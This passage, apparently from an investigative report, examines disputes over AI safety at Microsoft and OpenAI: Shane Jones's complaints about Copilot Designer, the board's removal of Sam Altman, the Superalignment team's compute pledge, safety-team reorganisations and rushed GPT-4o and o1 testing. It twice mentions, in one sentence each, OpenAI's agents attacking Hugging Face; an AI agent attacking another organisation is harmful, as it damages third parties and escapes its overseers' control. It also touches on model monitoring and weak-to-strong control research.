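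By the definition used here, dissolving the team counts as a removal. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team 14 months later. Nothing suggests that Microsoft was punishing the team for its memo or for asking Montgomery to reconsider. The company-wide layoffs could explain the March dissolution, but they explain the October cut less well, because Montgomery had linked that cut to the hurry to release OpenAI's models. Team members similarly said that Microsoft's leaders lost interest in long-term thinking as the company tried to ship AI tools faster than its rivals.

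Microsoft replied that it had kept the Office of Responsible AI and that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for its principles, both in that office and across its product teams. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft still working on AI risks. But Microsoft gave no figures, and a total that rose over six years could still have fallen in the last one. It also didn't answer the employees' main complaint, which was that Microsoft still had people writing principles but had lost the team that made sure designers followed them.

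### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Microsoft introduced Bing Image Creator more widely in March 2023, the same month it eliminated the team that had written the memo about the tool, and later renamed the tool Copilot Designer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns as academics call for better AI* (2024). By then it ran on DALL-E 3, a newer OpenAI model. The next employee to criticize it internally was Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead who had worked at Microsoft for six years.

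In December 2023 Jones told Microsoft that the tool was producing violent and sexual images. Windows Central reported that his months of testing had produced pictures of demons about to eat an infant, Darth Vader beside mutilated children, and women kneeling in their underwear next to a car crash. CNBC independently produced similar images with the tool.

In January 2024 Jones took his concerns outside the company. According to Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter to*, he said DALL-E 3 had security vulnerabilities that made it easy to create violent or sexually explicit images, and he accused Microsoft's lawyers of blocking his attempts to tell the public. A company can have a good reason to delay disclosing such a flaw, because publicity helps people exploit it before engineers have a fix. That reason would not justify never telling the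 public about a product that millions of people might use without knowing of the risk.

He met US Senate staff in February. On 6 March he sent letters to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. By then he had spent three months trying to get Microsoft to deal with the problem, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials and company’s*. Market Realist's *A Microsoft engineer has written letters to the FTC raising concerns over* (2024) reports that he also wrote to US senators.

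In the letter to Khan, Jones said that one of the most worrying risks was harmful content that the user had not asked for. His example was the prompt "car accident", which tended to produce sexualised images. This problem differs from the vulnerabilities he had described in January and is harder to fix with a list of forbidden words. The words "car accident" are harmless, so Microsoft would have to change the model or check the finished images. Unrequested harmful images also weaken the usual defence that the fault lies with people who misuse a product.

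Jones's main request was that Microsoft withdraw Copilot Designer from public use until it had better safeguards. He wrote that he had "repeatedly urged" the company to do this and that it had refused. He then asked Microsoft to add a notice to the product warning consumers of the danger and to change the app's age rating. Both changes would have been a far smaller burden on Microsoft than withdrawal, but neither would have stopped the tool from producing the images. They would have let parents and other users decide whether to accept the risk.

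Jones's complaint to the FTC also covered copyright, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech* (2024). Copyright had been a main concern in the ethics team's 2022 memo on the same tool. Jones added that the violent and sexual images broke Microsoft's own rules. That gave the FTC a reason to take an interest, since one of its jobs is to act against companies that mislead consumers about their products. The agency confirmed receiving the letter but declined to comment further, Fortune (2024) reported.

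By Jones's account, Microsoft overrode his objection when it refused to withdraw the tool. He wrote his letters under his own name, in detail and during the dispute, but they give only his side of private conversations. CNBC's test supports what he said about the images but cannot confirm how his managers or Microsoft's lawyers responded. Microsoft still employed him when he sent the letters, after three months of internal complaints and a public accusation against the company's lawyers.

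## OpenAI's board and the attempt to remove Sam Altman

In the disputes at Microsoft, employees could only ask executives to change their own decisions. In the autumn of 2023, two of OpenAI's most senior people took concerns about Sam Altman, the chief executive, to the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, the only body that could dismiss him. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were giving up their seats.

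### What Sutskever and Murati gave the directors

The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in a pretrial deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Sutskever and the three independent directors had just enough votes to outvote Altman and Brockman.

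According to his deposition, Sutskever discussed Altman with the independent directors, and put together a 52-page memo after one of them (most likely D'Angelo, he thought) asked whether he had screenshots. This suggests a less methodical effort than Reuters described when it reported from the 2026 trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. On the memo's first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared leaks, and did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

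Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who also expressed doubts about Altman to other directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The memo therefore gave the directors less independent support for her complaints than its length suggests. Sutskever also wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, says the firm asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and he chose OpenAI.

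Much of the material concerned management. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports Murati's testimony that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She called her criticism "completely management related". One item in the memo concerned events before Dario Amodei left to help found Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Altman's response may have been poor leadership, but it has little to do with product safety.

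Another section of the memo alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati for giving Altman feedback, which could have been important evidence of how he treated criticism. Diane Yoon, a colleague, had attended meetings between Murati and Altman, but Sutskever never spoke to her and recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so.

Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, an investigation for The New Yorker (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), reported that Sutskever's doubts about Altman grew as he became convinced that OpenAI was nearing AGI. He told another director that Altman should not "have his finger on the button". This safety objection was to Altman himself and did not depend on any particular model being dangerous. An executive who misleads colleagues is a bigger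 problem if the company is about to build something that could do enormous harm.

### The complaints about safety reviews

One section of the memo is titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB is the Deployment Safety Board, the joint panel with Microsoft, and Jason is Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. The dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before it dismissed Altman.

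Murati gave her version in a recorded deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. According to Futurism, she said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She then checked with Kwon. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

Her testimony is good evidence of what Altman told her, because she heard it directly. She depended on Kwon for what the lawyers had decided, and Altman could have misunderstood an ambiguous conversation with him. Sutskever's testimony does not independently support hers. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety board or whether Altman wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of Altman's position. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge",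 but no facts that changed his view.

So the depositions support the claim that Altman gave Murati false information about a safety review, which is serious. They do not establish the larger claim by Musk's lawyer that Altman released the model without a safety review, and they do not show that the model was dangerous.

Toner had her own complaint involving the same panel. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also failed to tell them about Microsoft's unreviewed test in India. In a May 2024 interview quoted in *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024), Toner said more broadly that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's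 few formal safety processes, making it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked.

The three enhancements are a better example than GPT-4 Turbo because the panel's records should show whether it approved them. Altman could have made an honest mistake about one meeting, but even that would have been a problem for the directors. If they wrongly believed that two of the enhancements had passed review, they had no reason to ask about them.

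Other complaints about Altman's candour had less to do with safety. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported Toner's statement that the directors learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Altman had also not told them that he owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Both omissions may have been innocent, since OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular, and Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. Toner acknowledged that he always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident, but argued that the directors had heard too many of them. That is a reasonable basis for losing trust in someone, but it is hard to explain to people who have heard of only one or two incidents.

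### Five days in November

The directors gave little explanation for removing Altman. They announced on Friday that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* reports that an internal memo then ruled out malfeasance. The article also quotes Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive two days after giving the job to Murati. After asking for the reasons, Shear wrote that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety".

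Because the board said so little, people came up with their own theories. One was that a research breakthrough called Q* had alarmed the directors, which Toner later called "totally false", according to Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. Al-Sibai complained in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman* that even in her first interview, in December, Toner would not say why she had voted to dismiss Altman. The directors may have stayed silent to protect Murati, who was running the company that weekend and had supplied much of the evidence, but their silence also weakened their case.

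Altman went home and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to the New Yorker investigation, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. The directors pressed him on a call to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call said he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not remember saying this, though he has not denied it. While he was briefly out of the job, he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

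OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent. Employees soon quoted a similar remark in their open letter, and Sutskever confirmed under oath that Toner had said something like this, and had put it more directly. The mission was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, so a director could in principle think it better for OpenAI not to exist than to be dangerous. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

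That weekend the board also discussed merging with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI employees began signing a letter to the board. They threatened to follow the two men to Microsoft, which had assured the employees of jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever.

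The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay and work for his successor. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money. Its job offers also let employees threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and OpenAI's collapse would have ended that sale. If the staff had carried out their threat, most of OpenAI's researchers would have continued their work under Altman at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority. Destroying OpenAI would therefore not have stopped the work, which was also the practical weakness in Toner's answer about the mission.

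The number of signatures shows that the threat was credible, but it is a poor measure of how many employees thought Altman was honest. Few had seen the evidence, most stood to lose money, and once most of their colleagues had signed, anyone who refused risked having to work for Altman if he returned. Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati also backed Altman's return because, in the words of Particle.news, she believed OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" (*Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). Neither said they supported him because the complaints had been wrong.

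Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way". He seems to have spent a year thinking about how to get a majority on the board and very little about the staff.

### The WilmerHale review

Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". WilmerHale also criticised the old board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

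The finding on safety covers only the directors' reasons for removing Altman. It is consistent with what Shear wrote at the time and with Toner's trial testimony that there was "no one single cause". It does not establish whether Altman gave the board false information about safety approvals. OpenAI did not address the three GPT-4 enhancements or GPT-4 Turbo in its summary.

The main objection to the review is that OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions against the evidence. The committee's members also got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI returned him to the board on the day it announced the findings. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. None of this shows that the investigators were biased. Sutskever,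 whom they interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers but was too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

OpenAI addressed parts of the complaint when it announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors to report problems.

### A defeated safety check, or a badly run dismissal

Toner and McCauley see the episode as the failure of a safety check. In The Economist in May 2024, they stood by their decision and wrote that senior leaders had brought the board "grave concerns" about a "toxic culture of lying", according to BGR. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports that they concluded OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough without regulation. OpenAI had put a nonprofit board in charge so that people without a financial stake could overrule those who had one.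 When the directors tried to do so, Microsoft, the investors and the employees, who all had money at stake, prevailed within a week.

Criticism of the directors is mostly about how they handled Altman's removal. Sutskever, who wrote the memo against Altman, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors relied heavily on one executive's screenshots, and they apparently never contacted at least some of the witnesses named in the memo. Toner also had a personal dispute with Altman. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and he then tried to push her off the board. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports her claim that he did this by "lying to other board members". Yet even Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point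 supported removing her.

Both accounts can be right, and the 2026 trial gave each some support. Sutskever, Murati and Toner described Altman under oath as not fully candid. Murati now runs a rival company, but Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, so he had some reason to protect it. Altman rejected the accusation and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The sworn evidence about safety reviews is thinner, and Sutskever's testimony about them is weaker than his memo implied.

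In this report's terms, the board accommodated Sutskever's request in full, and Altman's reinstatement reversed the accommodation. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, but Murati returned to her job as chief technology officer, so reprisals against the people who complained do not fully explain the outcome. Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, but not in protest. He testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company.

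The directors could have asked Kwon what he had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. If he had confirmed Murati's account, they would have had a specific false statement about a safety review to show employees that Friday. That evidence might not have outweighed Microsoft's job offers and the share sale, but employees would at least have known the board's accusation against Altman before they signed.

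## OpenAI's Superalignment team: promised compute and dissolution

While Ilya Sutskever was discussing Altman's removal with the other directors, he was also responsible for OpenAI's most ambitious safety project. He and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, led the Superalignment team, which studied how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI promised the team a large amount of computing power when it announced the project in July 2023. It dissolved the team ten months later, and people familiar with the team then told a reporter that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

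### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, committed the company to "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Compute means processing time on GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike was pleased, writing on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

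The pledge was narrower than many readers thought. It covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not compute it acquired later. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" when it reported the pledge, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* later described it as 20% of the company's total compute. OpenAI also pledged the compute to work on the alignment problem, not specifically to the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", so alignment work elsewhere in the company could count towards the 20%.

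An invented example shows how much the date matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, so that it owed 20 units. Suppose it then used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that. It could spend the 20 units evenly, or save most of them for the end:

| Year | Company's total use | Even plan | Late plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 units | 5 units (10%) | 1 unit (2%) |
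| 2 | 100 units | 5 units (5%) | 1 unit (1%) |
| 3 | 200 units | 5 units (2.5%) | 1 unit (0.5%) |
| 4 | 400 units | 5 units (1.25%) | 17 units (4.25%) |

Both plans keep the promise in full, but alignment research gets less than 3% of the compute the company uses over the four years. Under the late plan, the company would refuse a researcher who asked for 5 units in the first year, and the researcher would reasonably conclude that it was breaking its promise.

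OpenAI had a reason to use most of the promised compute late. Its plan was to first build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work.

### The refused requests

Half a dozen people told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team received far less than the promised amount in the compute budget that OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Kahn also reported that leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for "flex" compute, which is extra GPU time for projects that come up between budgets. According to his account, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

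All six sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back equity from former employees who criticised the company. Kahn described the sources only as familiar with the team's work, so some may not have been members.

Fortune's sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it sounds, because OpenAI had pledged the compute over four years and only ten months had passed by May 2024. At an even rate, the team would have received only about 4% of the secured compute by then. Fortune's headline said that OpenAI "never delivered" the compute, but the company still had more than three years to do so.

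The refusals are better evidence. The team had uses for more compute and was still far below the total that OpenAI had publicly promised. Leaders might have refused because they were saving the compute for later, but they could have told the team so. One source said that they never did, and that nobody had set out how to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year until a large final instalment. It still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

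According to Tech Brew, Farrow and Marantz reported in their April 2026 New Yorker investigation that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of all the compute OpenAI was using at the time, it would fit the late plan in the table. If it is a share of the July 2023 total, the team had received half or less of what an even schedule would have given it. Older chips also do less work per hour than new ones.

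It is not clear that OpenAI had broken its pledge by the time it dissolved the team, partly because the pledge was so loosely worded. But leaders with authority over the budget refused specific requests, so this case counts as an override.

Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after the board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The sources attributed this to the absence of Sutskever, who never came back to work after Altman's return and was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Leaders could also have been punishing the team for Sutskever's part in the attempt, but another source said the team had struggled for compute from the start. Murati's part in the refusals also makes it hard to treat them as Altman's revenge, since she had supplied most of the evidence against him.

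### Leike's resignation and the company's reply

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Sutskever later testified that he left to pursue a new idea, so only Leike's departure counts as a resignation in protest. Leike gave his reasons on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that the dispute had "finally reached a breaking point" (quoted by BTW Media). He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind".

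Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, read this as a complaint about both the team's resources and its say over the company's work. More GPUs would have addressed only the first. The team did research on future systems, and the July 2023 announcement gave it no vote on whether a product should ship.

Leike ended by addressing OpenAI's employees rather than its leaders, presumably because he had given up on persuading the people who controlled the budget. He told the employees, "I believe you can ‘ship’ the cultural change that’s needed" (Goldman, 2024).

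Altman and Greg Brockman replied jointly that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose with each model. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more effort into testing the models it was developing than into theories about how to make later ones safe. In the parts of the reply that Kahn reported, Altman and Brockman did not say whether the team had received its promised compute.

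OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. It described this to Bloomberg as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer. Microsoft had made much the same argument when it cut its Ethics and Society team.

The argument for integration has some merit here too, since alignment researchers who work beside the people training a new model can test their ideas on it early. But their work on a distant problem then has to compete with the host team's immediate needs. Integration also made the pledge almost impossible to check. While the Superalignment team existed, its members could compare the compute they had with what they expected. After OpenAI dissolved the team, the company could count any alignment work towards the 20%, and no single group could notice a shortfall.

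Several other safety-minded employees had already left. Transformer counted eight departures, including Sutskever's and Leike's. William Saunders had resigned from the team in February, and OpenAI had reportedly fired two of the team's other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April over alleged leaks. Alignment researcher Ryan Lowe, governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe had also left. Kokotajlo said he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when AGI arrived. By August, nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

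On 28 May, less than two weeks after the dissolution, OpenAI announced the board's Safety and Security Committee, as Fortune (2024) reported. The committee partly addressed Leike's complaint about safety processes but did nothing about compute. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had begun training its next frontier model.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, left after six years. He wrote that he had decided to "impact and influence AI’s development from outside the industry rather than inside", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI’s AGI Czar Quits* (2024). Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reported that he wanted to work for a nonprofit, where he would have more freedom to publish. He urged his colleagues to raise their concerns inside the company.

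Brundage also warned that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI. Much of the press treated this as an accusation, but he added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial. His wish to publish more freely implies some friction with the company, but it isn't an objection to a particular decision. He did not say that OpenAI had refused his team anything or forced him out.

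OpenAI continued most of the team's work, at least at first. The economic research group moved to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the rest of the staff went to various teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Rosie Campbell said that her work did not continue, and she left. It is unclear what happened to the team's budget. The chief economist's group has no known role in approving releases, so the move gave the economists no more power to stop one.

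Some of Brundage's projects went to the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026. Altman had announced the team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the company had confirmed to TechCrunch that the staff had new roles.

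Neither report establishes that the team had objected to anything, or that OpenAI broke it up for doing so. All seven people kept jobs at OpenAI, although Achiam resigned soon afterwards, in July 2026, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI again gave no account of the budget. Gizmodo also suggested that Mission Alignment succeeded the Superalignment team. That is misleading, because seven people promoting a mission could not have replaced a research programme meant to use a fifth of the company's 2023 compute.

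### The 2026 reorganisations

The changes in 2026 affected people much closer to release decisions. In March, Altman handed direct oversight of safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and of security to Brockman. This comes from a weak source, Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which relays a report by The Information.

In July, Chen told employees in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, an alignment researcher who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which draws on Wired's reporting, quotes Chen's explanation for the change, which was that OpenAI had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" because it was training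 models faster and releasing them more often.

Chen also claimed that safety staff would have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". OpenAI had made no such claim about the earlier break-ups. Outsiders could one day test it, for example by learning whether Glaese's teams had delayed a launch. Safety staff may be able to ask for changes earlier, but a safety lead who wants to stop a launch has to persuade a boss whose own researchers built the model. Wired's account does not say whether Heidecke objected to the merger.

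OpenAI then changed its Preparedness team, which it had created in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release. It had already moved the team's founder and leader, Aleksander Mądry, to another research job in July 2024, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denies.

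Constantin points out that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which separate senior researchers handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI said these leads, and another for AI self-improvement, all report to Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its original story and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed preparedness. The team has lost its own head, and whether it still exists depends on whether its members still work together, which neither the newspaper nor the company has documented. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the change, though Scandinaro lost his post.

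OpenAI gave two explanations for the change. According to the *Financial Times*, the company described it as "streamlining" before a planned sale of shares to the public. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The explanations are compatible, but only the second, which concerns safety, would justify reorganising this team a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

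This change matters more for releases than the end of Superalignment did, because OpenAI's formal review of a model begins with tests for catastrophic risk. A group that sees the results for every kind of risk may notice when a model is slightly worrying in several areas at once. Jain now has to notice that herself while also running the rest of safety. But there is no report that Preparedness staff had opposed a launch or asked for something that leaders refused. One source told the *Financial Times* of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among employees that the company was not focused enough, but this is a general concern rather than an objection to a decision.

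### Which dissolutions followed dissent

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, places Heidecke's departure in a long series of safety exits and team closures. In under two years OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, all of which count as removals by the definition used here. The evidence supports something like the silencing of critics in only one of these cases.

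Leike, one of the Superalignment team's two leaders, resigned after a long dispute with the company's leaders, during which his team had asked for compute and not received it. The dissolution was a response to dissent at least in that the dispute drove Leike out and left the team with neither of its leaders. It is less clear that OpenAI dissolved the team to get rid of dissent. According to Kahn, the company told staff about the dissolution after Leike had resigned, when it needed either new leaders for the team or a new arrangement. A document showing that executives had decided to break up the team before he resigned would make the case that they deliberately removed critics much stronger.

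The disbanding of AGI Readiness should not be called a response to dissent, because Brundage described his departure as his own choice and named no request that OpenAI had refused. There is too little evidence to call what happened to Mission Alignment or the two changes of July 2026 responses to dissent either. OpenAI also often reorganises outside safety. It recently shut down its video app, Sora, and lost several of its top business executives, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that some employees see the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. Showing that leaders single out safety teams would require knowing how long OpenAI's other teams of the same size usually last.

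## Objections to launch and testing schedules at OpenAI, from GPT-4o to the 2026 security warnings

OpenAI's Preparedness team faced its first big test in the spring of 2024. It had to check GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, for catastrophic risks before a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already set. Safety staff asked for more time and, by one account, did not get it. Employees complained about later launches too, and in 2026 two of them warned executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing. Some months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

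### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously, and GPT-4o was its first major chance to apply the testing rules it had written since. Three people told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests so that the company could launch in May. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and it finished the tests in a single week despite complaints from employees.

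Many of the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated the tests as an afterthought. William Saunders, who had resigned from the Superalignment team that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work before product launches. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so the problem probably predated them.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) reported in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that the team had nine days and that people worked more than 20 hours a day. According to their source, safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not change. Google was expected to show new AI features at its developer conference on 14 May, and OpenAI scheduled its launch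 for 13 May to draw attention away from them. If the source is right, Murati overrode the safety teams, though someone above her may have fixed the date.

OpenAI told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with what a representative of the Preparedness team told the Post. He said he had realised in April that time would be tight, and described a team fitting its tests around a date it already knew.

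The same man gave the best defence of the launch. He said that a week was enough to complete the tests, although he called the timing "squeezed". He had agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the new version of GPT-4o turned out to be alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. His team rehearsed the tests and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

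The fallback plan protected the public only against dangers that the testers could find in a week, although having a tested model in reserve makes the launch party look much less reckless. The representative said that the team did not want to repeat the experience. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process" and promised to give later models the extra testing time that the objectors had asked for.

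The testing also extended beyond that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, its published safety report on the model, covers work by more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. They worked from early March to late June, well past the launch. OpenAI held back some multimedia features in May while it continued its safety work, which helps explain the later testing.

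Kahn and colleagues' source said the team had judged GPT-4o safe on a preliminary assessment, before it had finished and verified all its tests. After the launch, a safety researcher found that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do things. The researcher told colleagues that the risk might be "high", and OpenAI had said it would not release a model with a high risk in any category. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that the correct rating was "medium".

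OpenAI may be right about the flaw, but if the researcher had got the same result before the launch, the company would have had to find the flaw before release instead of while people were using the model. OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely, but this is weak evidence about persuasion because people who have been talked into a false belief do not usually report it as a product fault. The company's April 2025 rules have no threshold for persuasion, so a similar finding would no longer count against a release in the same way.

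Four months after GPT-4o, OpenAI launched o1, a model designed to reason through problems. Kahn and colleagues, citing one anonymous source, reported that many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, but that Altman wanted to impress investors in a funding round and the company overruled the teams. OpenAI responded with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of the board's safety committee, who said that o1's release had shown rigorous evaluation. OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body only in the month of the launch, so it is unclear whether the two directors could have stopped it. Their assurance about safety also did not address the objectors' complaints about quality, such as o1's inconsistent performance.

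### From months to days

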